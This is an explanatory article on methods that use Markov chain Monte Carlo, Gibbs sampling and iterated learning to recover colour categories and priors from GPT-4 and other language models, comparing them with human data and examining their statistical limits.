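# Jian-Qiao Zhu's work on recovering representations from language models with Markov chain Monte Carlo

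## How a series of choices can reveal a category

In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhu, Yan and Griffiths applied a method from cognitive psychology to a large language model. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 thousands of short questions about colours, arranged so that the answers together would map the colours the model associates with a strawberry, a lemon and four other objects. They worked from answers partly because companies keep the internals of many models private, and partly because methods that read individual artificial neurons become less effective as models grow. Psychologists face a similar problem because they cannot observe people's mental representations directly.

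Zhu earned a doctorate in psychology at the University of Warwick, then worked as a postdoctoral researcher with Thomas Griffiths at Princeton, and now runs the Machine-Augmented Cognition Lab at the University of Hong Kong.

In this line of work, the representation of a category c is a probability distribution p(x|c) over items x, which is high for items that fit the category well and low for items that do not. For strawberry colours, x consists of hue (an angle on the colour wheel, from 0 to 360), saturation (from 0 for grey to 100 for vivid) and lightness (from 0 for black to 100 for white). A plausible p(x|strawberry) peaks among the vivid reds, falls through pinks and darker reds, and is close to zero for blue. The distribution shows which colour fits the category best, how much colours vary within the category, and whether they cluster around one centre or several, as grape colours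 might around green and purple.

One way to measure p(x|c) is to show someone every item and ask how well each one fits the category. This is feasible for colours if the grid is coarse, but the number of items multiplies with every added dimension. Ten steps on each of three dimensions make a thousand items, and ten steps on each of nine make a billion, nearly all of which belong to no category anyone cares about. A more efficient procedure would ask mostly about items with high p(x|c), without knowing beforehand which those are.

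### A random walk that settles on the category

A Markov chain is a sequence of states in which each state depends only on the one before it. Here a state is an item, such as a colour. If the chain can get from any state to any other and does not run in a fixed cycle, the probability of finding it in a given state after many steps settles to a value that does not depend on where the chain started. These long-run probabilities make up the chain's stationary distribution.

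Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method from statistical physics, starts with the distribution one wants to sample and constructs a chain that has it as its stationary distribution. After discarding the early steps, the researcher can use the remaining states as samples. Neighbouring states resemble each other, so a thousand states from the chain carry less information than a thousand independent draws.

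At each step, a proposal distribution q(x'|x) generates a candidate x' from the current item x, usually by making a small random change to x. An acceptance rule then gives the probability A(x'|x) of moving to x'. If the chain does not move, x counts as a sample again.

The oldest acceptance rule, which Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published in 1953, always accepts a candidate that is more probable than the current item, and accepts a less probable one with probability p(x'|c) / p(x|c). People do not behave like that. Shown two reds, one of them slightly more like a strawberry, they will not pick the better one every time. The Barker rule, from 1965, is softer:

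A(x'|x) = p(x'|c) / (p(x'|c) + p(x|c))

The Barker rule has the same formula as Luce's choice rule, which psychologists already used to describe human choice. Under Luce's rule, people pick each of two options with a probability proportional to its strength. If one red is three times as probable as the other under the category, they pick it three times out of four. The Metropolis rule often converges faster on a computer, but the Barker rule is useful because a person's choices can replace the calculation.

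Why does a chain that follows the Barker rule end up sampling p(x|c)? Suppose its states already follow that distribution, and compare the traffic between two of them. The probability of being at x, proposing x' and accepting it is

p(x|c) · q(x'|x) · p(x'|c) / (p(x'|c) + p(x|c))

and the probability of the reverse move is

p(x'|c) · q(x|x') · p(x|c) / (p(x|c) + p(x'|c))

With a symmetric proposal, meaning q(x'|x) = q(x|x'), the two expressions are equal because both contain the same product divided by the same sum. Statisticians call this equality detailed balance. Every pair of states exchanges equal amounts of probability, so no state gains or loses any overall, and p(x|c) does not change, which makes it the stationary distribution.

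For example, suppose p(x) = 0.1 and p(x') = 0.3. The chain accepts a proposed move from x to x' with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and one from x' to x with probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Without the common factor q, the flow is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 from x to x' and 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 from x' to x. The Metropolis rule also balances, but at 0.1 each way, so it moves more often. Both rules depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so comparing two colours at a time is enough, and nobody has to put an absolute number on how strawberry-like a colour is.

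### Experiments with people

In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), Sanborn and Griffiths turned the algorithm into an experiment by using a participant's choices as the acceptance rule. On each trial, the participant sees the current item next to a random variation on it and chooses which one belongs to the category. The chosen item becomes the current item for the next trial.

Sanborn and Griffiths also argued that the answers should follow the Barker rule. The participant weighs two hypotheses: either the first item came from the category and the second from somewhere else, or the reverse. If both hypotheses are equally likely initially, and "somewhere else" is about equally likely to produce either item, Bayes' rule gives the first hypothesis a probability of p(x₁|c) / (p(x₁|c) + p(x₂|c)). This has the form of the Barker rule, but people's answers follow the rule only if they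 choose each item in proportion to the probability that it came from the category. Someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would always choose the likelier item. Psychologists have often observed people choosing in proportion to the probabilities, which they call probability matching, though motivated participants can be more deterministic.

To check the method against a known answer, Sanborn and Griffiths taught people an artificial category. Fifty participants learned to tell "fish farm" fish, whose heights followed a bell curve, from "ocean" fish, whose heights were spread evenly over a range. Different groups learned bell curves with different means (3.66 or 4.72 cm) and standard deviations (1.3 or 3.1 mm). Between blocks of training, participants chose which of two fish came from the farm, and their choices generated three chains that started from different heights. Most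 participants needed about 20 trials before their chains first crossed. Over the next 60 trials per chain, the sample means matched the trained means well. The samples were more spread out for groups trained on wider bell curves, but they tended to be too spread out, perhaps because people perceive heights imprecisely. These results come from 40 participants. Eight of the other ten were excluded because their chains never crossed, which makes the method look somewhat more dependable than it was.

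*Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin, 2010) reported this experiment again along with several others. One of these varied the question, asking participants which fish came from the farm, which was the better example, or which was more likely to have come from there. With twelve participants per wording, none of the three produced samples that differed significantly from the trained distribution in mean or spread. In a pilot study where all the training came first, one participant's chains converged and then drifted away together, apparently because the test items were changing the category the participant had learned. Alternating training with testing seemed to prevent this.

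The experiments with artificial fish show that the method can recover categories the experimenter supplied. Recovering categories that people already have is more interesting. The 2007 paper demonstrated this with animal shapes and a single participant, and Sanborn and colleagues extended the demonstration to eight participants. The items were rotating stick figures with nine adjustable parameters, including neck length, head length and tail angle. Each participant made 999 choices for each of four animals (giraffe, horse, cat and dog), divided among three chains. The average figures mostly looked like the intended animals.

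In the experiment, a participant's samples for one animal occupied between 0.002% and 0.006% of the space of possible figures, so almost all the figures in an exhaustive test would fall outside the category. A randomly chosen figure would fall in the giraffe region about once in 25,000 tries.

For comparison, the same participants sorted 1,000 random figures into the four animals. These figures came from a narrower range of parameters that earlier researchers had used, and only 0.4% of the chains' samples fell inside it. Eighty other people then compared the average animals from the two procedures. The share who chose the chains' version was 99% for giraffes, 73% for horses and 69% for dogs, but only 25% for cats. The narrow range put sorting at a disadvantage, but sorting also has a more basic problem as a way to find a category's centre. It locates the boundary between categories, and categories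 with quite different centres can share a boundary. Conversely, the chains' samples were a poor guide to sorting. Distributions fitted to them predicted the participants' choices on 32% of trials, where guessing would give 25%.

### Replacing the choice with a slider

A choice between two items yields at most one bit of information. The experimenter also has to tune the size of the proposed changes, because the chain moves slowly if they are too small and cannot make fine adjustments if they are too large. Sanborn and Griffiths ended their 2007 paper by suggesting that people might instead carry out Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that redraws one dimension at a time while holding the others fixed, if someone found a clever way to get them to do it. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) did this in *Gibbs Sampling with People* by having participants use a slider.

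Suppose the current colour is a blue with hue 200, saturation 70 and lightness 45. A participant sees it with the word "strawberry" and a slider that changes only the hue, and moves the slider to 355, a red. The next participant adjusts the saturation with the hue fixed at 355, the one after that adjusts the lightness, and then the cycle returns to hue. If people's slider positions follow the category's distribution for that dimension, given the current values of the others, the stationary distribution is again p(x|c). There are no proposals to tune. Each answer on a slider with 101 positions can provide up to 6.7 bits of information, although imprecise placement reduces this. Here one answer moved the chain from blue to red, which might take many trials with small accept-or-reject steps.

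Harrison and colleagues compared the two methods on eight words, running five chains of 30 steps for each word, and had a separate group of 322 people rate how well the resulting colours matched. The slider produced better matches and reached them sooner, even after the researchers accounted for its longer trials. Many colours from the binary choices had little to do with the word. For example, the samples for "grass" had a secondary peak at red, and those for "lemon" had one at blue. Changing the proposal size or question wording did not visibly fix the binary method's poor results.

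A third version, in which several people answered each step and the chain moved to the mean of their answers, did better still. Zhu and colleagues, who later used these data as their human benchmark for GPT-4, report five people per step, but Harrison and colleagues averaged ten responses in the colour study and five in a study of faces. Averaging removes noise, but the more answers go into each step, the less the chain explores and the more it moves towards the best match. It therefore produces a narrower version of the category, which is more useful for finding the most typical lavender than for finding the range of shades people would accept.

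### One person's categories

In the colour study, each step came from different people, so the chains describe what a group shares. Recovering one person's category is harder because that person has to supply every step. Sanborn and colleagues tried it with apples, grapes and oranges. Each participant answered about 2,000 questions per fruit, but the chains had probably still not explored the whole distribution. In 2024, Yan, Chater and colleagues concluded in *Recovering individual mental representations of facial affect* that slow convergence makes the method impractical for individuals.

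Haijiang Yan, who also worked on the GPT-4 study, has since tried to speed up the method. In *PriorProbe*, Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026) tried to recover individuals' priors about facial expressions, meaning how strongly a person expects to see an emotion such as sadness or anger before looking at the face. Their procedure alternates two kinds of trial. The participant first sees an emotion label and picks which of two faces fits it better, then sees the chosen face and picks which of two labels fits it better.

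A neural network trained to recognise expressions acts as a "gatekeeper", favouring plausible candidates to save trials. These proposals are not symmetric, so the q terms no longer cancel as they did in the derivation of detailed balance, and the chain converges to a mixture of the participant's judgments and the network's predictions. Yan and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to labels that the network favoured.

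Fifty-five people completed 1,000 trials each, then labelled 65 new photographs that the network could not classify confidently. The network alone predicted 23.9% of a participant's labels, compared with 14.3% for random guessing among seven emotions. Combining it with that participant's recovered prior raised the figure to 37.1%, and predictions improved for 49 of the 55. Part of the gain comes from the choice of photographs, because the network gave several emotions similar probabilities for each one and the prior could therefore change the prediction easily. It is also unclear how much of each "prior" is an expectation about faces. Someone who tends to answer "neutral" when in doubt would do so in both halves of the experiment, and that habit would also improve the predictions.

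## Four ways of asking GPT-4 for the colour of an object

Zhu and colleagues tested whether an algorithm built from GPT-4's choices recovers a category better than asking for it directly. They tried four procedures on six objects from the colour study by Harrison and colleagues, which supplied human answers for comparison: chocolate, lemon, strawberry, grass, eggshell and lavender. People in that study saw colours on a screen, while GPT-4 judged written codes such as [0, 75, 50] for hue, saturation and lightness. The results date from January 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times.

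The temperature was 1 throughout, so GPT-4 sampled each output token with the probability it assigned to that token. At temperature 0 it would have given much the same answer every time, so repeating a question would have been pointless. Each run of a procedure lasted 500 iterations. Every procedure except direct prompting had four runs per object from different random starts, for a total of 2,000 iterations.

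### What GPT-4 saw and what it answered

In direct prompting, GPT-4 is told that it is a participant in a colour judgment task and asked for one colour code to match a named object. In the published example, the answer for strawberry is [0, 75, 50], a medium red. Each answer counts as a sample. The procedure recovers p(x|c) only if GPT-4 draws its answers from the whole category, but it may instead keep giving the best example. A person asked 500 times for the colour of a strawberry would probably say "red" every time, which reveals little about the range of reds they would accept.

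Direct sampling replaces the open question with a yes-or-no one. The researchers draw a colour at random from the whole space and ask whether it matches the object. In the strawberry example, GPT-4 accepts [1, 77, 53], a red, and rejects a greyish violet and a pale green. The accepted colours are the samples. Every colour is equally likely to be drawn, so by Bayes' rule the samples follow p(x|c) if GPT-4 says yes with the probability that the colour belongs to the category. If it instead accepts every passable red and rejects everything else, the samples will cover the passable reds evenly. Most of the questions are also about colours that have nothing to do with strawberries.

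In the MCMC method, the prompt gives GPT-4 two colour codes, and GPT-4 answers "A" or "B" for the one that better matches the object. The chosen colour is the next sample.

Gibbs sampling is a text version of the slider task. GPT-4 is given a colour code with one number missing and fills in an integer. In the published example, the chain starts from a purple with hue 270 and saturation 50, and GPT-4 fills in a lightness of 50. It then answers 0 when the hue is missing and 75 when the saturation is missing. Each completed code is a sample. After these three answers the chain has reached [0, 75, 50], the same colour GPT-4 gave in the direct prompting example. The match may be a coincidence of the illustration, but both procedures ask GPT-4 to produce numbers, whereas direct sampling and MCMC ask it to judge colours it is given.

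### Three steps of a strawberry chain

The MCMC example begins with a choice between [11, 99, 30], a dark brownish red, and [12, 71, 56], a lighter orange-red. GPT-4 picks the orange-red. The algorithm makes a small random change to it, which produces [7, 78, 53]. GPT-4 compares the two and picks the new colour, so the chain moves there. GPT-4 also picks the next candidate, [2, 70, 51]. The chain has now recorded the three colours GPT-4 picked, and the hue has moved from 12 to 2, close to pure red. If GPT-4 had rejected the last candidate, the chain would have recorded [7, 78, 53] a second time.

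Each comparison is a separate prompt containing only the current pair. GPT-4 has no record of its earlier choices and cannot tell which colour is the current state, so the next state can depend only on the present one, as a Markov chain requires. Human participants, by contrast, remember earlier trials.

Zhu and colleagues also randomised which colour appeared as option A, since a language model may favour one position. If the current colour always came first, a preference for A would keep the chain from moving. Random order prevents this, but the bias still makes the recovered category flatter than it should be. Suppose one colour is three times as probable as another, and on 40% of trials GPT-4 ignores the colours and picks A. It will then choose the more probable colour 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65% of the time instead of 75%, so that colour will appear only about 1.9 times as probable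 as the other.

On 90% of trials, the candidate comes from a normal distribution centred on the current colour, with a variance of 30 (a standard deviation of about 5.5) in each dimension, so most proposed changes of hue are smaller than 11 degrees. Because the steps go in random directions and partly cancel out, the typical distance covered grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Even if GPT-4 accepts every step, a 180-degree change of hue takes about 180² / 30 = 1,080 steps, and a run has 500.

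The other 10% of trials avoid this problem by proposing a colour chosen uniformly at random from the whole space. A run contains about 50 of these jumps. If a category fills 2% of the space, an average of one jump per run will land in it, and others will land closer to it than the starting point was. Without the jumps, a chain that started in the blues would probably still be far from strawberry at the end.

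Harrison and colleagues had used steps with a standard deviation of 30 in their own MCMC experiment, which covers 180 degrees in about 36 steps. When they tried a standard deviation of 10, the chains often failed to reach the right kind of colour within 30 steps. The GPT-4 experiment used 30 as the variance, so its steps were less than a fifth as long as those in Harrison's experiment.

### Checking that the chains had settled

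Chains that start from different colours should end up describing the same distribution. The usual check is the Gelman–Rubin diagnostic, or R-hat, which looks at one quantity at a time, such as lightness. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, describe it as the standard deviation of all the chains' values pooled together, divided by the typical standard deviation within one chain. For N samples per chain, it is

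R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + V/W)

where V is the variance of the chains' means and W is the average variance within a chain. Suppose lightness varies with a standard deviation of 5 within each chain, but the chains' means vary with a standard deviation of 10. Then V/W is 4 and R-hat is about 2.2, so the chains are clearly in different places. As their means come together, R-hat falls towards 1.

Zhu and colleagues used the common convergence threshold of 1.1 or less. Gibbs sampling typically converged within 10 iterations, or about three passes through the three dimensions. MCMC was the slowest to converge, as it had been with people.

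The threshold is rather lenient. In a long run, chains can meet it even when the standard deviation of their means is almost half the spread within a chain. Vehtari and colleagues recommend 1.01 because they found that R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before the chains converge. They also recommend at least four chains, which the GPT-4 study had.

Fast convergence means the method needs fewer steps, but it is only weak evidence that the results are accurate. If GPT-4 nearly always fills in a hue of 0 for strawberry, the chains will agree almost at once, whether or not it would also accept hues of 350 or 10. An anonymous reviewer suggested starting the MCMC chains from the colour GPT-4 gives when asked directly. This would save early steps but weaken the convergence check, which works best when the chains start far apart.

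### How close GPT-4 came to people

To compare GPT-4's colours with people's, Zhu and colleagues divided the colour space into 1,800 bins (18 for hue, 10 for saturation and 10 for lightness) and estimated the probability of each bin. They then measured the difference between the human distribution p and GPT-4's distribution q with the formula

H² = ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the bins. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no bins in common. The study calls this the Hellinger distance, although strictly it is the square of that distance, as Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016), in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*, define it. Expanding the square shows that H² is 1 minus the sum of √(pᵢqᵢ), which measures overlap. If p is split evenly between bins 1 and 2, and q between bins 2 and 3, the overlap is 0.5 and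 H² is 0.5 as well.

The formula compares the distributions bin by bin and ignores how far apart the bins are. If all of GPT-4's lemon yellows fell in the bin next to people's lemon yellows, the distance would be 1, the same as if all of them were blue. The mode distance helps because it is the straight-line distance between the most probable colour in each distribution, but the study does not give its unit. A distance of 5 would be hard to see on the original colour scales, but a distance of 5 bins could be half the range from black to white.

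The table gives the distributional distance for each object, with the mode distance in brackets. Lower values mean a closer match to people. The figures are averages over the four runs for every method except direct prompting. The last row gives the average across the six objects.

| Object | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | MCMC | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 (9.2) | 0.96 (4.6) | 0.85 (4.0) | 0.95 (7.7) |
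| Lemon | 1.00 (13.5) | 0.99 (5.0) | 0.95 (3.2) | 1.00 (9.3) |
| Strawberry | 0.80 (5.1) | 0.93 (5.5) | 0.93 (4.7) | 0.93 (9.1) |
| Grass | 1.00 (6.3) | 0.99 (5.9) | 0.98 (5.5) | 0.99 (6.5) |
| Eggshell | 0.98 (3.7) | 1.00 (4.9) | 0.96 (5.7) | 0.87 (3.6) |
| Lavender | 1.00 (5.4) | 0.87 (3.8) | 0.81 (5.8) | 0.97 (3.6) |
| Average | 0.96 (7.2) | 0.96 (5.0) | 0.91 (4.8) | 0.95 (6.6) |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the adaptive methods, MCMC and Gibbs sampling, "significantly surpass" direct prompting and direct sampling. They report no statistical test of this, and the table supports it only modestly, and only for MCMC. On each measure, MCMC comes closest to people for four of the six objects. But its average mode distance is barely better than that of direct sampling, and its modes for eggshell and lavender are further from people's than those of any other method.

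Gibbs sampling does best on both measures for eggshell and finds the closest mode for lavender. Averaged over the objects, it is better than direct sampling by less than 0.01 on distributions and clearly worse on modes, so being adaptive doesn't seem to be enough.

Direct prompting has the best distribution score for strawberry, 0.80 against 0.93 for each of the other methods. A method that keeps giving the same answer can score well on this measure if that answer matches enough of the human colours. If all of GPT-4's strawberry answers had fallen in a single bin, that bin would need to hold only 4% of the human colours to give a score of 0.80, because 1 − √0.04 = 0.80. For lemon, direct prompting scored 1.00 and had the largest mode distance in the table.

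Even the best result, 0.80 for strawberry with direct prompting, is far from the human distribution, but this does not show that GPT-4 had strange ideas about colour. In *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations*, Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) had GPT-4 rate how strongly it associated each of 71 colours with each of 70 concepts. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's average ratings (0.87 for lemon and 0.61 for strawberry), compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human group. The two sets of results are compatible because ratings that rank the yellows above the greens can correlate well with people's even if the exact peak is slightly off. The ratings also needed only 71 questions per concept. A coarse grid is still practical in three dimensions, but Zhu's colour study did not include one among its static methods.

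### Limits of the comparison

Some of the distance in the table comes from having too few samples for so many bins. Han and colleagues proved that even the best possible estimator is reliable in the worst case only when both samples are much larger than S/ln S, where S is the number of bins. With 1,800 bins, that is about 240. Each GPT-4 run has 500 iterations, but neighbouring states of a chain resemble each other, so a chain provides fewer than 500 independent samples. The human chains contain only 150 colours per word. If each iteration of direct sampling was one question, it may have produced far fewer than 500 usable colours per run, because it keeps only the colours that GPT-4 accepts.

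Sparse samples make every method look worse. Suppose people and GPT-4 had exactly the same distribution, spread evenly over 100 bins. By a rough calculation, the distance between 150 independent human samples and 500 from GPT-4 would still average about 0.17. If the distribution covered all 1,800 bins evenly, the average would be about 0.86. Sparse samples therefore probably cannot explain distances above 0.9 for a category as compact as lemon.

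Averaging people's answers at each step also made the human benchmark artificially narrow. GPT-4 gave one answer per step, so it would not have matched the benchmark even if its answers had varied exactly as individual people's do.

A more basic problem with using people as the standard is that the aim was to recover GPT-4's own p(x|c), which nobody knows. A method that recovered it perfectly could score badly because GPT-4 differs from people, and an inaccurate method could score well because its errors happen to spread the samples into bins that people use. The fish experiment avoided this problem because Sanborn and Griffiths had supplied the category themselves.

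Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, tested language models on a task with a known answer. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, for numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 99. Separate requests to the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, gave a badly distorted distribution. Gibbs chains, in which the model redrew some of 16 numbers after seeing the rest, came closer to an even distribution. In the version trained to follow instructions, separate requests were biased and the bias carried over into the chains. GPT-4 is also trained to follow instructions, so a chain may not have removed any bias in its direct answers.

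MCMC and Gibbs sampling differ in two ways, so it is also hard to tell why MCMC did better. MCMC changes all three dimensions at once and asks for a choice, while Gibbs sampling changes one dimension and asks for a number. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) changed one feature of a generated image at a time, as in Gibbs sampling, but had models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose between the old image and the new one, as in MCMC. They had first considered letting the models set a slider, but the models tended to move it back and forth in tiny steps. GPT-4 could fill in a missing hue because the numbers in a colour code have a known meaning, but a model can infer little from a slider position on an image generator until it is given the resulting picture.

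Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the methods work only as far as a model's responses fit the assumptions behind the algorithm, such as the Barker rule for MCMC. They did not tune the proposal distribution or the temperature, though doing so might have improved the results or reduced the number of questions. In the published version, they add that the methods need testing outside colour, and that language models may be biased towards answering yes, which would affect direct sampling in particular. They also leave open whether GPT-4 uses the recovered representations in other tasks. The discovery would be much less interesting if the colour distributions appeared only when someone asked about colours.

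### From colours to hypotheses

Zhu and colleagues also proposed using such chains for Bayesian inference, to sample from p(h|d), the probability of a hypothesis h given data d. This has the same form as the probability of a colour given an object. A researcher could show a model some data and two hypotheses, ask which is more likely, and use its choices to form an MCMC chain. Other researchers had used language models to translate problems from ordinary language into probabilistic programs, which then did the inference. The proposed method would instead use the model's own judgments for the inference.

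The colour experiment did not test the idea. The algorithm must also propose new hypotheses, and a small random change to a scientific explanation is harder to define than a small change of hue. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more advanced samplers such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could replace the simple ones, but that method needs the gradient of the log-probability, which a series of choices doesn't directly provide.

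Choi and colleagues have since used language model chains to help work out from a table of data which variables influence which. Their chains redraw one variable at a time given the others, so the model's general knowledge shapes the resulting synthetic data. They used these data to build a prior over causal structures, and found that it could improve the structures learned from real datasets. In one variant, the model chooses between a variable's current value and a random alternative, an approach they credit to the GPT-4 colour study.

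## Checking whether a model's answers can be treated as samples

All of these chains depend on the model choosing with the probabilities the algorithm requires. In MCMC, if the model is choosing between two colours and one is three times as probable as the other, it must pick the more probable one 75% of the time. Zhu and colleagues assumed, without testing, that GPT-4 does this.

### What the wrong probabilities do to a chain

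If a model exaggerates its preferences by cubing the probabilities before it chooses, its choices still fit the Barker rule perfectly, but for a different distribution, in which every p(x|c) has been cubed and rescaled. The chain settles on that distribution. When one item in a category is really three times as probable as another, the model picks it over the other 96% of the time, and the chain recovers odds of 27 to 1. A bell-shaped category comes out 58% as wide as it should be, and a second peak a third as high as the main one almost disappears.

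If a model exaggerated its choices, the chains would not reveal it. They would still move freely, agree with one another and pass the R-hat check, because exaggerated choices from a broad category look just like faithful choices from a narrow one. Researchers need outside evidence to catch the error, such as a test category whose true shape they know. Lowering the temperature also exaggerates choices, and a temperature of 1/3 cubes the token probabilities. A temperature of 1 adds no sharpening, but it cannot undo any sharpening from training.

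If the model always picks the better item, the chain never accepts a worse one, so it climbs to a peak and stays there. One chain for grapes might stop at green and another at purple, and R-hat would then be high because the chains disagree. With a single peak, all the chains would stop at about the same colour and appear to have converged. The acceptance rate is a better check. Neighbouring colours are almost equally probable, so a chain that follows the Barker rule accepts nearly half of all small steps, while a climbing chain accepts fewer and fewer. Repeating one close comparison many times would also reveal the problem, because the model would give the same answer every time.

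Answering by position has the opposite effect. As calculated in the previous section, a model that answers by position 40% of the time turns a 3 to 1 preference into about 1.9 to 1, even when the order is randomised. The distortion is larger for a whole category, because the model picks even a colour that doesn't fit at all 20% of the time, so it can't favour any colour over another by more than 4 to 1. If a category fills 2% of the colour space, and all colours inside it are equally good and all colours outside it equally bad, the chain would spend less than 8% of its time inside the category.

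Asking the same question with the options swapped exposes this bias, and so does comparing three items. Under the Barker rule the odds multiply, so a model that prefers A to B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1, must prefer A to C by 9 to 1. With the position bias, the first two comparisons each give 1.86 to 1, which implies 3.4 to 1 for A over C, but the model would give only 2.8 to 1. The three-item test doesn't detect cubed preferences, because cubed odds also multiply (27 times 27 is 729, which is 9 cubed).

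### Reading the choice probabilities directly

Measuring how often a person would choose one shade of red over another requires asking the same question many times, and the person remembers the earlier times. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single letter and the researcher can see these probabilities, one query gives the exact chance of each choice. The software then uses a random number generator to draw an answer from these probabilities, so the researcher needs to check whether the probabilities are correct.

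In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a task with a known answer. They asked small open models for a random digit from 0 to 9 and read the probabilities of the first output token. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B gave every digit between 5% and 14%, while the version further trained to follow instructions and reason gave one digit 66% and another 31%. OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed a similar contrast. Gu and colleagues had to turn off the models' reasoning because a model that reasons first may settle on a digit before answering, and the probabilities of its final answer are then little evidence of how it chose.

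Picking a random digit is a different task from judging which colour suits a strawberry, so a model could fail at one and succeed at the other. But if training GPT-4 to follow instructions made it favour the better-matching colour more strongly, the recovered categories would be too narrow.

### Recovering a prior by iterated learning

The same assumption matters for a second kind of chain, iterated learning, in which each estimate generates the data for the next. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted this method to try to recover GPT-4's priors, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence about the particular case.

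In one example, GPT-4 predicts that a random 20-year-old man will live to 65. A program then draws a new age at random between 1 and 65 and gets 51. GPT-4 predicts that a random 51-year-old man will live to 78. The program draws 32 from the range 1 to 78, GPT-4 answers 89, and the chain continues.

Let h be the man's lifespan and d his current age. The program draws d from p(d|h), the probability of meeting a man at age d if he will live to h. If GPT-4 draws its answer from the posterior p(h|d), which is proportional to p(d|h)p(h), the two steps form a Gibbs sampler for the pair. If h follows the prior p(h), drawing d from p(d|h) gives a pair from the joint distribution, and replacing h with a new draw from p(h|d) gives another. The new h therefore also follows the prior, so the prior is the chain's stationary distribution.

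Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 iterations for each task, using GPT-4 Turbo at temperature 1, and treated the final answers as samples from the prior. One task was about coin flips, and six were about everyday quantities: men's lifespans, film takings, poem lengths, pharaohs' reigns, film running times and cake baking times. In two more tasks, about causes, GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had a gene switched on without a certain protein and how many of 16 did with it, then predicted both numbers out of 100. In one version the protein could switch the gene on, and in the other it could only prevent the gene from being switched on.

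Earlier studies had published people's priors only as figures, so Zhu and Griffiths compared them with GPT-4's by eye. The peaks matched for all six everyday quantities. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4 was more accurate. In the version published in 2025, they add that GPT-4's priors were often less variable than people's. That could be a real difference, but sharpened answers would also make the priors look less variable.

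For the causal tasks, Zhu and coauthors also checked whether the recovered prior could predict GPT-4's answers to new problems. It did slightly better than a uniform prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely. The correlation with GPT-4's answers rose from 0.85 to 0.86 for proteins that switch genes on and from 0.72 to 0.79 for proteins that prevent this. In the preventive case, however, the typical error also rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.27.

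They then turned to questions that GPT-4 tends not to answer when asked directly, such as when superhuman AI will arrive. Each prompt gave a year in which human-level AI was achieved and asked when superhuman AI would follow. The program picked the next prompt's year at random between 2024 and GPT-4's last answer, with each year equally likely. The median final answer was 2042. Similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony.

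These dates depend heavily on the researchers' choice of an even draw. Suppose GPT-4 had added ten years to whatever date it received. Each draw would halve the distance from 2024 on average, and GPT-4 would then add ten years. The answers would settle at a median of about 2043, regardless of the starting year or GPT-4's prior for when human-level AI will arrive. GPT-4 may not have followed such a rule, but a plausible date is only weak evidence that the chain has found a prior.

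### How a chain can produce a false prior

In the coin task, GPT-4 received the outcome of 10 flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and the program used that prediction to generate the next 10 flips. Over 12 iterations, the estimates drifted towards 0% and 100% heads. Read as a prior, these estimates put most of the probability on coins that land the same way nearly every time. Zhu and Griffiths pointed out that experiments with people had produced the same U-shaped distribution.

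Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose the model has no prior and just repeats the proportion it sees. After 3 heads in 10 it predicts 30 in 100, and the program flips a coin with a 30% chance of heads. Successive rounds might give 4 heads, then 6, then 5. Eventually a round comes up all heads or all tails. The model then predicts 100 or 0, and every later round repeats that result.

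The starting value determines how often each ending occurs. Repeating a proportion does not change it on average, so chains that start with 3 heads in 10 still average 30% heads at the end. Since every chain finishes at 0% or 100%, 70% of them end at all tails and 30% at all heads. The procedure alone produces this histogram of endings, even though it looks like a prior for extreme coins. By a rough calculation, about two thirds of such chains would reach 0% or 100% within Zhu and Griffiths's 12 iterations, which fits their description of a distribution with most of its mass near those values.

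Cui and Yu therefore proposed varying the starting value, which eventually stops affecting a chain that samples from a prior but keeps affecting one that repeats proportions. They ran the coin task on six models at temperature 1, with starting values between 0 and 10 heads.

| Model | Does the start affect the result? | Where the chains end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | All heads or all tails, in line with the starting proportion |
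| GPT-4o | No | Nearly always all heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | Mostly all tails |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | No | Spread around 50% heads |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | Mostly low proportions of heads |

GPT-4o's results show why the test is not enough. Its chains end in the same place from any start, but Cui and Yu attribute this to GPT-4o avoiding predictions of zero heads. A chain can therefore escape from all tails but not from all heads, so every chain eventually ends at all heads. That is not a plausible account of what GPT-4o expects from coins.

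All six models passed the test on the lifespan task, which Cui and Yu took as a sign that the models' answers were random draws. A model that simply fit the data would predict that a man will die at his current age, since that lifespan makes meeting him at that age most likely, and none of the models did this. But a model that answered 80 for every man would also pass, without sampling anything. Passing therefore rules out only some of the alternatives to sampling from a prior, though failing is good evidence that a chain is not doing so.

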